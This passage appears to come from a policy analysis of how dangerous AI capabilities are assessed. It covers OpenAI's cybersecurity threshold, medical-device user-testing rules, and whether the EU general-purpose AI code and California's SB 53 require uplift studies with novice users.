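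Definitions of dangerous capability in agents give the user almost no role. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Novice trials add little to an assessment against this threshold, because the definition assumes that the user contributes almost nothing.

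Regulators ask for tests with intended users mainly when a product counts as a medical device. EU rules require devices meant for laypeople to work properly given laypeople's skills. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of intended users try a device. Whether these rules apply depends largely on the purpose a company states for its product, so they usually don't cover a general chatbot, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

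Rules for advanced models leave developers more choice. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists human uplift studies as one of several methods for assessing severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require tests with novices. A developer could probably comply with both without testing its model with untrained users.
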